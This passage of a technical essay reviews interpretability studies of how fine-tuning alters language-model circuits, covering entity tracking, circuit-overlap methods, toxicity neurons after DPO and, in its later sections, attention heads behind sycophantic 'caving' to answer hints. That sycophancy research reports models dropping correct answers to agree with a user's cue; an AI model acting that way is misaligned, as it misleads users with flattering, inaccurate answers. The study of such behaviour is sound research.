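Part of the growth comes from the procedure. The researchers admitted 90 heads for Llama and 200 for each of the arithmetic models before pruning, which removed only 18 and 25 respectively. Had they admitted 200 for Llama, its circuit might well have been larger too. Another test suggests it would have been. When they removed all seven position transmitters, the 72-head circuit's score fell to 2%, but the full Llama model still scored 23%, so other heads in the base model could evidently do some of the same work. Some of these may be backup heads, which become active only when the usual ones are missing.

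In an appendix experiment, the researchers kept Goat's 175 circuit heads in untuned Llama and ablated all the others. Accuracy rose from 66% to 77% without any change to the weights, closing 11 of the 16 points between Llama and Goat. The researchers suspect that Llama contains negative heads, which push the output away from the correct answer, and that ablating them lets the rest of the circuit do better. On this reading, the base model already had many of the extra heads, they already worked, and fine-tuning gave them more influence over the output.

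FLoat's 175 heads helped Llama much less, raising it only to 69%, which is close to the noise. Choosing which heads to keep is also a kind of search, and this search used a model that was already fine-tuned. The ablations by Nguyen and colleagues suggest that removing the right parts can often improve a model. An improvement from ablation shows that the remaining heads can do the task when others are silent, but not that fine-tuning works the same way.

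Whether fine-tuning amplified a circuit or built a new one depends on what the extra heads did before. The shop's fine-tuned model, for example, might have three heads that carry the weekday where the base model had one. If the other two had always carried the weekday weakly, fine-tuning amplified them. If they had carried prices, fine-tuning built two new carriers, even though the model still finds the next day by the same method and the later components read the result as before. Both cases would count as revealing under a criterion of same method, but only the first would under a criterion of same parts. For the boxes, testing the roles of the roughly 120 additional heads in Llama itself, one group at a time, could settle much of this. Given the 77% result, I expect that a fair number already played these roles in Llama, at least in Goat's case.

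### Patching from one model into another

In their last experiment, Prakash and colleagues used cross-model activation patching to test which step improved. They gave the same prompt to Llama and to either Goat or FLoat, then replaced the outputs of one group of heads in Llama with the outputs of the same heads in the other model. They did this for each of the four groups.

Patching the value fetchers raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. Patching the position transmitters also improved its accuracy substantially. The paper infers that the fine-tuned models send better position information and retrieve the object more effectively.

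This result does not prove that the old value fetchers account for the whole gain, because the patched heads came from the 175-head circuits. Of the 56 value fetchers patched from Goat, at most 27 belong to the corresponding group in Llama's circuit, so the patch included at least 29 others. The old circuit could therefore explain less than half of the gain.

The patching also happens late in the computation, so the value fetchers' outputs in Goat depend on everything Goat did beforehand, including any improvement in its earlier heads and MLP blocks. The value fetchers write the answer more or less directly, so patching in their outputs is close to patching in Goat's answer. The experiment shows that the improvement passes through the value fetchers, but it could have arisen anywhere upstream.

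Patching the position transmitters is more informative. After that patch, Llama's own later heads still had to find the object, and they did so better with Goat's position information than with Llama's. This would be very unlikely if Goat represented positions in a new way, so the two models still share a way of representing them, whichever heads produce it. This is the study's best evidence that the mechanism survived fine-tuning, and it does not depend on counting heads.

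### Later work on how models find the right object

More recent research suggests that models don't find an object by its position alone. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters, using prompts with up to twenty groups of linked items. They found that the models combine three mechanisms. In the positional mechanism, the model determines which group the question concerns, say the ninth, and retrieves the item there. In the lexical mechanism, it looks for the group that contains the word in the question. In the reflexive mechanism, it follows a pointer to the answer word itself, produced at an earlier step.

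They designed pairs of prompts for which each mechanism would produce a different answer after patching. Position was decisive for the first and last groups. In the middle of a long list it accounted for only about 20% of the answers of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and many of the rest fell on neighbouring groups. They could predict the model's output well by adding up three signals for each group i:

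Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

The first term is a bell curve centred on i_P, the group that position selects, and the curve is wider when that group is in the middle of the list. The brackets equal 1 for the groups that the lexical and reflexive mechanisms select (i_L and i_R) and 0 otherwise. On a scale where 1 means identical predictions, the mixture scored 0.95. A model that put all the probability on the exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all groups as equally likely.

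Gur-Arieh and colleagues say that the earlier evidence for a positional mechanism with seven boxes had low faithfulness. Prakash and colleagues had seen signs of this when they varied the second prompt, for instance by adding an extra box at the start or by adding filler text. Patching the position transmitters then produced the predicted object only 16% to 38% of the time.

In the box prompts, the object comes before its label. Because a transformer reads from left to right, its representation of "apple" cannot contain anything about Box F. This rules out the lexical mechanism, so we would expect the reflexive one to contribute. But the test for objects patched in an object that was absent from the first prompt, and a reflexive pointer to an absent word retrieves nothing. The three tests could therefore have missed such pointers altogether. If fine-tuning on arithmetic had sharpened the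 pointers and left the positional signal unchanged, the base and fine-tuned models would still have appeared to use the same mechanism. They would actually be using the same mechanisms in different proportions, which is arguably still enhancement, though of something the study did not measure.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the same four groups of heads in CodeLlama-13B, with 106 heads in total, and in Gemma-2-2B, with 50. The researchers set the size of each group from a bend in the scores rather than choosing a number beforehand. In Gemma, the circuit alone did better than the full model, just as Goat's heads did in Llama, so interfering heads may be fairly common. The heads that tie an object to its box were mostly different for the original list and for a later instruction to put another object into a box, yet in CodeLlama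 the researchers could exchange one set for the other with little loss. Different heads can therefore do the same job even within one model, which is a reason not to make too much of 54 out of 72.

Their results also show that the capability is narrow, since the circuit looks up something the text has stated. When objects are added, moved or removed, the models gather the relevant information once the question is asked, rather than keeping a running record of the boxes. They handle removal by marking the object as gone, largely regardless of which box the text says to remove it from. If the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, CodeLlama will usually omit the hat when asked what Box 3 contains.

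Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied prompts that swap the contents of two boxes. In four Gemma and Llama models, they found circuits of 38 to 83 heads that retain at least 85% of the full model's accuracy. They interpreted the groups of heads using the roles from the earlier study, so some of the resemblance to that study's circuit comes from the method. But the models left the original links between boxes and objects in place and redirected the lookup when the question arrived, which fits the idea that heads pass an address. In the Gemma models, changing either the address that the heads were looking for or the addresses stored with the boxes and objects could redirect the lookup, but in the Llama models only changing the stored addresses had much effect.

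None of this later work compares a model before and after fine-tuning. Oh and Demberg and Gur-Arieh and colleagues used only instruction-tuned models, and Tang and colleagues did not trace the circuit in the Llama model that CodeLlama was built from. Comparing Llama with CodeLlama would be a natural next step, since training on code improves entity tracking more reliably than training on arithmetic. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) reports consistent gains from code across model families and sizes, and at best marginal gains from mathematics, although one of the mathematics datasets was about a hundred times smaller than the code data. The 16 points that Goat and FLoat gained from arithmetic may therefore be unusual.

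The starting point was also unusual, because Llama could already name the right object two times out of three and so must have had a working circuit. When a base model almost never succeeds, there may be no such circuit, and we can't tell from this study how often fine-tuning then has to build one. Prakash and colleagues nevertheless suggest that making base models safe can greatly reduce the risk of fine-tuning introducing dangerous behaviours, but one task that the base model could mostly do is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

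## Changed connections between the same components, and what circuit overlap shows

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar objection to earlier studies. In one, the base model already solved about 98% of the problems. Prakash and colleagues fine-tuned on general data rather than on the task they were testing. Wang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning under such conditions mainly enhances what the model already has. They chose arithmetic problems that their base models mostly got wrong, and concluded that fine-tuning keeps most of the same components but changes many of the connections between them.

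In the shop's model, fine-tuning would change the connections between existing components if the next-day block merely had the wrong input. Researchers gather evidence of such a change by finding one circuit before fine-tuning and another after it, then counting what the two share. That count depends heavily on how researchers find the circuits.

### Scoring every connection at once

Patching one connection at a time is slow, because even GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, or edges. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which takes only a handful of runs to estimate the effect of patching every edge.

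It improves on edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies the gradient estimate described earlier to single edges. For an edge from component u to component v, with z and z′ the outputs of u on the clean and the corrupted prompt, the formula is:

EAP score = (z′ − z) · ∇ᵥL(x)

Here x is the clean prompt and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input of v. The gradient gives the slope of the loss only at the clean prompt, so the estimate fails if the loss is flat there and steep further away. Suppose the carrier head's output is a single number, 1 on the Tuesday note and 0 on the Friday note. The loss is zero while this number is above 0.5, then climbs steadily to 3 as it falls to 0. Patching the edge would raise the loss by 3, but the slope at 1 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

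EAP-IG averages the slope over m points between the corrupted prompt x′ and the clean one, blending their token embeddings:

EAP-IG score = (z′ − z) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

With m = 5, and assuming the head's output moves evenly with the blend, the points lie at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The slope is −6 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so the average slope is −2.4. The score is (0 − 1) × −2.4 = 2.4, reasonably close to the true effect of 3.

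The circuit consists of the edges with the largest absolute scores. EAP-IG still only approximates real patching. On one of the six tasks that Hanna and colleagues tried, circuits from EAP-IG levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 0.8.

To compare two circuits A and B, researchers commonly use Jaccard overlap, the number of parts they share divided by the number of parts that appear in either:

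J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If the shop's base and fine-tuned circuits contain the same four components, their component overlap is 1. If each circuit has four edges and they share only two, there are six distinct edges in total, so their edge overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. Overlap also falls when one circuit is much larger than the other. Llama's circuit for the boxes has 72 heads and Goat's has 175, with 54 in common. Their overlap is therefore 54/193, or 0.28, even though Goat's circuit includes three quarters of the heads in Llama's.

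### Arithmetic that the base model mostly gets wrong

Wang and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia-1.4B, a 24-layer model. They fine-tuned it separately on each task, using 2,000 to 5,000 problems and holding back a fifth of them to find circuits and test accuracy.

| Task | Base model | After LoRA, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Add or subtract, numbers up to 100 | 46.9% | 97.4% |
| Add or subtract, numbers up to 500 | 9.9% | 69.7% |
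| Multiply or divide | 39.8% | 96.3% |
| Continue a number sequence | 15.7% | 92.7% |
| Find the least common multiple | 18.8% | 92.8% |
| Evaluate a linear function | 32.0% | 98.6% |

These gains are far larger than Goat's 16 points. But random guessing would almost never give the right answer, so a base model with 47% or even 10% accuracy already had some way of doing the arithmetic. The experiment therefore tests what happens when fine-tuning strengthens a weak capability, not when it adds a missing one.

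At each checkpoint during fine-tuning, the researchers took the top 5% of edges as the circuit. They counted how many components and edges entered or left it between consecutive checkpoints, then divided the average for each by the number of components or edges in the original circuit. By this measure, edges changed two to three times as fast as components. The changes shrank as training went on. New components appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, new and removed edges clustered in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed. The pattern was much the same with training of all the weights instead of LoRA, and in two larger models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters.

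The factor of two to three is weaker evidence than it looks. Pythia-1.4B has about 400 heads and MLP blocks, and roughly 230,000 edges if we count them as Hanna and colleagues do for GPT-2. The top 5% is more than 11,000 edges, and each component is attached to more than fifty of them on average. A component leaves the circuit only when it loses its last edge, so edges would change faster than components after almost any disturbance, including noise in the scores. The measure also counts an edge twice if it drops just below the cutoff at one checkpoint and returns at the next.

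Comparing a circuit's change during fine-tuning with the change measured without any training would be useful. Wang and colleagues came close to measuring this baseline. They altered between 10% and 90% of the problems, found the circuit again in the same model, and computed its edge overlap with the original circuit. The overlap was much higher in the pretrained and fine-tuned models than in a randomly initialized one, which they use to argue that the circuits are stable enough to study. The same figures could show how much more the circuit changes during fine-tuning than when only the problems change, but Wang and colleagues do not make that comparison.

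It is also unclear what the base model's circuit computes. Its faithfulness was above 80% on most tasks, but faithfulness compares a circuit with the model it came from, so a circuit can score well while getting most problems wrong. Some of the edges that fine-tuning removed may have helped produce the wrong answers. Tracing the base circuit only on problems that the base model solves would help separate those edges from the ones that produce correct answers.

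Even if the edges did change, the phrase "same components, new connections" can mislead, because a transformer has no separate weight for the edge between a head in layer 10 and a block in layer 14. They connect through the residual stream, and the strength of the connection depends on what the head writes to it and what the block reads from it. Fine-tuning can change an edge only by changing a component, either at one end of the edge or further upstream. An MLP block with thousands of neurons can stay in the circuit after fine-tuning while computing something quite different.

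There is some practical evidence that the changes occur in layers that matter for fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues picked the five layers with the most edge changes, then fine-tuned the base model again with a higher LoRA rank in those layers. On number sequences this reached 92.2%, compared with 81.7% for five randomly chosen layers and 83.4% for ordinary LoRA with slightly more trainable parameters. The differences were smaller on the other tasks, and they report an average improvement of 2.46% over ordinary LoRA. They also used a higher learning rate in the selected layers on most tasks, which may account for part of the gain. The result identifies useful layers, but it doesn't show whether the connections in those layers changed or the components themselves did.

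### Combining two circuits

The base model solves only 0.9% of two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. It would solve about 19% if it could do each step at the rates in the table and the steps succeeded independently. The model therefore seems to lack something beyond the two separate skills, perhaps the connection that passes the result of the subtraction (here, 16) to the multiplication.

Wang and colleagues merged the circuit for addition and subtraction with the one for multiplication and division. They then compared this union circuit with the circuit for the two-step task.

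| Circuits compared | Shared among top 100 edges | Shared among top 1,000 edges |
|---|---|---|
| Union and two-step task | 69 | 470 |
| Addition/subtraction and multiplication/division | 51 | 357 |
| Addition/subtraction and number sequences | 42 | 286 |

They conclude that the union approximates the circuit for the combined task. If so, fine-tuning may have produced a nearly new ability largely by connecting existing parts. A criterion for when fine-tuning reveals an existing mechanism would then have to cover whether the connections between those parts count as part of the mechanism.

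The comparison doesn't establish this. Neither control involves the two-step task, so we cannot tell whether the union does better than the multiplication circuit would alone. There is reason to suspect it doesn't. In the paper's examples, the clean prompt is (43 − 7) × 21 and the corrupted one is (43 − 7) × 88. EAP-IG scores an edge by how much its input differs between the two prompts, and a transformer processes tokens from left to right, so everything it computes before 21 or 88 is identical. Any part of the subtraction that the model finishes by then scores exactly zero. The circuit for the two-step task may therefore be mostly a multiplication circuit, which the union would contain.

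Accuracy on the two-step task was 65.5% when the union was used to choose which layers got the higher LoRA rank, 67.2% when the two-step circuit was used, and 62.3% when the layers were chosen at random. Ordinary LoRA at rank 32 reached 64.7%. These differences are too small to support strong conclusions.

### When the base model already succeeds

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) ran the study with the 98% base model, *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, in which the model should complete sentences like "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to" with "Rebecca". In the known circuit for this task, some heads detect that "Mark" occurs twice, others steer attention away from it, and the name movers copy the remaining name into the prediction. The circuit also has negative name movers and backup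 name movers, which are like the negative and backup heads suspected in Llama.

Chhabra and colleagues measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. This difference rose from 3.55 in the base model to 11.56 after three passes through the data and 26.83 after a hundred. The circuit also grew, from 1.92% of the model after one pass to 2.68% after a hundred. The researchers found no new kind of mechanism. Existing heads, including the negative name movers, became stronger, and some backup heads began to act as regular name movers.

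They also ran the original circuit inside the fine-tuned models, so we can calculate how much of the gain it explains, as for Goat. It explains at least 77% after three passes and about 99% after a hundred. This is a much clearer case of strengthening than the boxes task, where the original circuit explained less than half of the gain. But the base model was already nearly always right, and most of the training made it more confident in answers it would have given anyway. Wang and colleagues are therefore right that we can learn little from this task about how fine-tuning produces new successes.

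In a second experiment from the same study, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to give the wrong name, so that Mark gives flowers to Mark. After five passes, the logit difference had dropped to −11.06. The effects were concentrated in the heads of the original circuit, but one of the main name movers now promoted the repeated name and suppressed the right one. The negative name movers also reversed. Measuring overlap by listing the heads involved would therefore give much the same list as before, even though the model now favors the wrong name.

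### Fine-tuning can also shrink a circuit

The circuits for the boxes and for indirect objects both grew, but *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) found that ordinary LoRA fine-tuning usually shrinks circuits. The paper tested four simple behaviours, including indirect object identification, in eight models with up to four billion parameters. After fine-tuning, the smallest adequate circuit had about half as many edges as before. It was smaller in 24 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour.

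These results may be compatible, because the studies measured circuit size differently, and the same model's circuit could grow by one method and shrink by another. Senthil Kumar looked for the smallest circuit whose accuracy came within five points of the full model's, counting an answer as correct if the right word outranked a few alternatives. If fine-tuning widens the margin between the right word and the alternatives, a circuit can lose many edges and still rank the right word first. Chhabra and colleagues required their circuits to reproduce the size of the margin, which had grown enormously. Prakash and colleagues began with more heads for the fine-tuned models than for Llama.

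This study used fine-tuning only as a comparison. Its main method, condensation, repeatedly removes the weakest edges and trains a LoRA addition so that the remaining edges reproduce the original model's outputs. The resulting circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those EAP-IG found in the untouched models, and some had only three edges. Yet a typical condensed circuit chose the same answer as the original model on 96.5% of the test problems.

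Typically, all the edges of the condensed circuit were already in the circuit that EAP-IG found in the original model. If a 400-edge circuit shrinks to 40 of its own edges, the Jaccard overlap is only 0.1, even though no edge is new. A low overlap therefore does not show that fine-tuning replaced the circuit or built new connections.

### How much unrelated tasks overlap

High overlap is not much easier to interpret. Li and Subramani compared circuits in five models for six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and school science questions. They found each circuit twice, once with EAP-IG and once with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different signal passed backwards through the network.

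| EAP-IG circuits, unless noted | Heads and MLP blocks | Individual MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one example's circuit that recurs in most examples of the task (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Overlap between circuits for two different tasks | 0.56 | near zero for most pairs |
| Overlap between the two methods' circuits for one task | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

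At the level of heads and blocks, two circuits for different tasks resembled each other more than two circuits for the same task in the same model did. For example, removing the circuit for science questions damaged addition about as much as removing the circuit for addition. Li and Subramani attribute this largely to MLP blocks that the model seems to need for everything. In one Llama model, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks.

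The results for individual neurons were the opposite. Removing a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task much more than removing another task's neurons, but different examples of the same task used mostly different neurons. In one of the models, circuits built from features resembled the neuron circuits more than the component circuits.

We should therefore expect roughly the same components before and after fine-tuning even if the model has changed how it does the task. To show that fine-tuning preserved the mechanism for arithmetic, a study would have to find that the arithmetic circuits from before and after resemble each other clearly more than either resembles a circuit for another task, such as grammar. Wang and colleagues report no such comparison. The low agreement between methods doesn't directly undermine a comparison that uses EAP-IG both times, but it does mean that the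 circuit a researcher identifies depends on the method as well as on the model and the task.

Wang and colleagues have two partial defences. First, arithmetic may have more components of its own than most tasks do. Addition was an exception in one of Li and Subramani's tests, where ablating the components that belonged only to its circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. Second, Li and Subramani ranked components, whereas the main claim about fine-tuning concerns edges, which seem to distinguish tasks better. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that any two tasks had a component overlap of at least about 0.25, while their edge overlap was often between 0.05 and 0.15.

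The same amount of overlap can accompany very different degrees of shared function. Hanna and colleagues compared the circuit for naming a capital's country with the circuit for naming a thing's category, such as "gems" for diamonds. The two circuits had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot capture this difference. It also doesn't reflect which parts are shared, and a single edge from the input to the first MLP block can be essential to the whole circuit.

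### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

Better methods might make the circuits agree, but only if there is a single right circuit to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether there is one, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then tested every possible subnetwork on its own.

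Eighty-five of the circuits computed XOR perfectly. For each one, the researchers found an average of about 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, consistently with their activations. That made more than 45,000 interpretations in total. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, although the search left out many of the larger circuits. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but not to one.

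If 85 circuits fit the same unchanged network, a researcher could find different circuits before and after fine-tuning even if the network had not reorganized. There may also be several defensible answers to whether a mechanism was "already there", depending on which circuit we take to be the mechanism.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are much simpler than language models. XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from the noise they added), so a circuit has few cases to get right. Some of the 85 circuits presumably differ only by a neuron that doesn't affect the output. They argue, reasonably, that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should show why. They also suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets us predict and control what the model does.

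### Tests that do not count shared parts

The earlier studies' strongest evidence does not depend on overlap, so it does not require deciding how many shared heads make two circuits the same. Prakash and colleagues put position information from Goat into Llama, and Llama's own later heads used it to find the right object. Chhabra and colleagues moved only the attention patterns, so that a head in the original GPT-2 attended to the same positions as the fine-tuned head but still processed the information there with its original weights. The heads in the original circuit then performed their functions better.

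Running a circuit alone on a new task is also more informative than ablating it. Ablating an MLP block that every task needs will damage every task, but a circuit running alone must contain everything the task requires. Most of the unrelated circuit pairs that Hanna and colleagues tested had almost no faithfulness to each other's tasks, despite sharing components. This somewhat supports the finding that Llama's 72 heads still work inside Goat. The support would be stronger if Prakash and colleagues had compared those heads with the heads of another task's circuit instead of random heads.

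Patching between models shows that the receiving model can use the inserted information, which is evidence about the parts that receive it. The part that supplied the information may still be new. If fine-tuning built the shop's carrier head from nothing, but the head wrote weekdays in a form that the base model's next-day block could already use, the patch would still work perfectly.

However, when we ask whether connections changed, we often want to know about the receiving part itself. If the base model names Wednesday once it receives the carrier head's output from the fine-tuned model, its next-day block already worked and lacked only the right input. A researcher could run a similar experiment on the two-step arithmetic task by finding where the fine-tuned model represents the result of 61 − 45, copying that representation into the base model, and checking whether the base model now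 multiplies 16 by 45. If it does so about as often as it solves ordinary multiplication problems, the multiplication machinery was already there and fine-tuning supplied its input. Wang and colleagues did not try this, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning connected old parts or changed what those parts do.

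## Training that changes when an existing circuit is used

Fine-tuning could also leave the shop model's next-day circuit intact and change only which texts activate it, so that it now responds to order notes. To establish this, a researcher has to show that the circuit already works in the base model on some other kind of input, and that the same circuit produces the fine-tuned model's new answers.

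### Toxic neurons that stopped activating

In an early study, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small older model, write less offensive text. Its toxicity score on provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the neurons that promote offensive words had hardly changed. They activated less because many tiny weight changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream away from the values that activate them. When Lee and colleagues made a few of these neurons easier to activate, the toxicity returned.

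In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej, Lee and colleagues measured how much of the improvement these neurons explain. They set the toxic neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO. This reproduced about 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium and between 2.5% and 16.5% in three larger models. Doing the same for every neuron whose change had pointed away from toxicity matched or nearly matched DPO's effect. That is not very surprising, because these neurons make up more than half of all the MLP neurons and were selected for having changed in the right direction. The toxic neurons survived training, but their lower activation explains only a small part of the new behaviour.

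### Heads that follow a hint

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied a behaviour that fine-tuning seems to switch on. A model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly changes its answer to B when the prompt also contains "I think the answer is B", even though B is wrong. They call the hint a cue and the change caving. They also used three other cues: a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an example in the prompt that shows the same question with a wrong answer. Fine-tuned models caved to all four, at rates from 4% to 98%.

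To find the heads responsible, they took cases where the cue had changed the answer, patched in each head's output at the last token from a run without the cue, and checked whether the correct answer came back. They ranked the heads this way, then patched the top eight together, mostly on cases not used for the ranking. Patching them reversed 92% of the answer changes in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B. Patching random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. In Qwen-2.5-14B, patching the top eight reversed only 44%, so the effect there depends on more heads.

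The four cues seem to share this circuit. When Gupta and colleagues selected the heads using three kinds of cue and tested them on the fourth, the heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the switches in the two models tested.

They divide the heads into readers, which attend mostly to the letter of the cued option, and writers, which attend mostly elsewhere but have a large effect on the answer. These labels are uncertain because the cued letter also appears in the list of options, so a head may attend to it because the model is about to choose that option.

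The circuit may also not be specific to cues. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied which attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matter when the model caves to a user's opinion. As a control, they swapped the letters of two options without stating any opinion, which gave the model a legitimate reason to answer with a different letter. Heads from layer 17 onwards mattered in both cases, which suggests that they retrieve whatever answer the model is going to give. Some heads in earlier layers mattered only when the user had stated an opinion.

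Gupta and colleagues found Llama's main writer in layer 17 and one of its strongest heads in layer 18, so their circuit probably includes some general machinery for choosing an answer. Any base model that can answer multiple-choice questions must have such machinery, so finding it there is less remarkable than finding a mechanism dedicated to agreeing with people.

### How the prompt format misleads

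Prompts for assistants use a chat format, with special markers showing where the user's and assistant's turns begin. Fine-tuning teaches a model this format, which a base model may have barely learned. Gupta and colleagues found that giving both models identical prompts in chat format can reverse the result. The table gives the caving rate on questions that both models answered correctly without a cue.

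| Model | Plain text: base | Plain text: fine-tuned | Chat format: base | Chat format: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 70% | 62% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71% | 25% | 2% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 58% | 0% | 48% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33% | 43% | 19% | 77% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51% | 19% | 46% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 25% | 8% | 20% | 15% |

When tested in chat format, the first four models appear to have learned to cave from fine-tuning. In plain text, however, their base models already caved often, and only OLMo caved more after fine-tuning. That increase was not statistically significant when the researchers scored the generated text instead of the probabilities of the answer letters.

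The four base models answered 11% to 16% of the questions correctly in chat format, no better than guessing, so the comparison covers only 31 to 51 questions per model. Many of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses that hardly depended on the question, so a cue had little chance of changing them.

The same problem can affect any comparison of circuits before and after fine-tuning. If the shop's engineer tested both models only on order notes, she would find the next-day circuit in the fine-tuned model but not in the base model, and would wrongly conclude that training had built it. To avoid this mistake, she would have to test the base model on text that it can continue correctly.

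### Did fine-tuning rewrite the heads?

Gupta and colleagues next tested whether the difference in caving came from the heads' weights. They copied the query weights (which help set where a head attends) and output weights (which set what it writes) of three readers and three writers from the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, into its fine-tuned version, Tulu-3-8B-SFT. If fine-tuning had put cue-following into those weights, the copy should have reduced caving. The model chose the cued option on 80% of the prompts with a cue before the copy and on 81% to 82% afterwards.

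Copying the first twelve layers of the fine-tuned model into the base model raised its choice of the cued option in chat format from 21% to 90%. Its accuracy without a cue rose from 3% to 72%. Copying only the MLP blocks of the first two layers raised the choice of the cued option to 57%. Much of what makes a model cave in chat format therefore seems to lie well before the heads that carry out the caving, perhaps where the model first processes the chat markers.

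However, the copied heads still received input from fine-tuned layers, so the test cannot show that the heads would act the same way in the base model. It also leaves other weights untested, although in Tulu, copying the key and value weights made no difference either. Gupta and colleagues therefore claim only that fine-tuning did not build the circuit they identified, and they allow that it may have changed those heads in other ways.

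A different experiment gives better evidence that the heads already worked before fine-tuning. The researchers prompted the base Llama model in chat format, with eight ordinary user-assistant exchanges before each question. On questions where a fine-tuned model gives in to the cue, these exchanges raised the rate at which the base model chose the cued option from 22% to 69%. Resetting the three readers and three writers undid 53% of the switches that the exchanges had caused, while resetting random sets of heads undid at most 7%. The base model had not been fine-tuned, so these heads must already have been able to move it toward the cued option. Almost all of the effect came from resetting the writers, and resetting the readers alone undid only 2%.

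The chat roles mattered too. The researchers also wrote the same eight texts as questions and answers without the chat markers. On 41 items that the base model answered correctly either way, it caved on 46% with the chat roles and on none without them. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the items come from only 11 questions, but the contrast is large.

### Two hundred examples and one direction

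A small amount of fine-tuning is enough to produce the same change. Gupta and colleagues used LoRA to train the base Llama model on about 200 generic assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. In chat format, the resulting models chose the cued option on 86% to 94% of the prompts, compared with 80% for Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which was trained on a mixture of 939,000 examples. Intervening on the eight heads found earlier in Meta's own fine-tuned Llama undid 54% to 73% of the switches in the models trained on about 200 examples. Even training on 200 examples of code raised the rate of choosing the cued option to between 81% and 91%.

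Nothing in these examples rewarded agreement with the user, so caving here is a side effect of learning to respond in chat format. The comparison slightly overstates the effect of the small runs, since their models answered only about half of the questions correctly without a cue, compared with 73% for Tulu's, and a model that does not know the answer can follow a cue without abandoning a correct one. But on questions chosen without regard to any model's answers, the cue raised the probability of the wrong option by 47 percentage points for both the small runs and Tulu. Almost any limit on fine-tuning data would allow two hundred examples, although they match the large mixture only in this effect.

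The researchers also reproduced the effect with a steering vector. They computed the average difference between the activations h of the fine-tuned and base models at the last token, in layer 12, on prompts that contained no cue. They then added this difference to the base model's activations:

v = mean(h_SFT) − mean(h_base), and h′ = h + v

On 120 test items, the base model now chose the cued option 87% of the time, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned model. Adding a random direction left the rate at 18%, the same as for the base model alone.

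The vector v is the same for every question, so it cannot contain information about which option a particular cue recommends. The base model must already have had a way to identify that option, and adding v caused the model to use it. This is stronger evidence that training changed when an existing circuit is used than the similarity of two lists of heads would be.

It is less clear what v represents. With v added, the base model answered only 40% of the questions correctly without a cue, compared with 79% for the fine-tuned model. A vector computed from chat prompts without multiple-choice questions pointed in a fairly similar direction but raised the rate only to 28%. The trigger may therefore depend less on being an assistant in general than on recognizing, in chat format, that the next token should be an answer letter.

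### What the last stage of reinforcement learning changed

Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 have public checkpoints from the end of each training stage: SFT, then DPO, then RL on tasks where a program can check the answer. This let Gupta and colleagues measure how much a cue raised the probability of the wrong option before and after the RL stage. The effect grew by 1 to 12 percentage points in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of these increases were statistically significant. The exception was a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights barely changed during RL.

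To see where this increase came from, the researchers swapped attention patterns between the two checkpoints. They ran one checkpoint on a prompt but made six of its middle layers attend wherever the other checkpoint's layers attended on the same prompt. Everything else used the checkpoint's own weights. They then calculated

M = change in the cue's effect after the swap / difference in the cue's effect between the checkpoints

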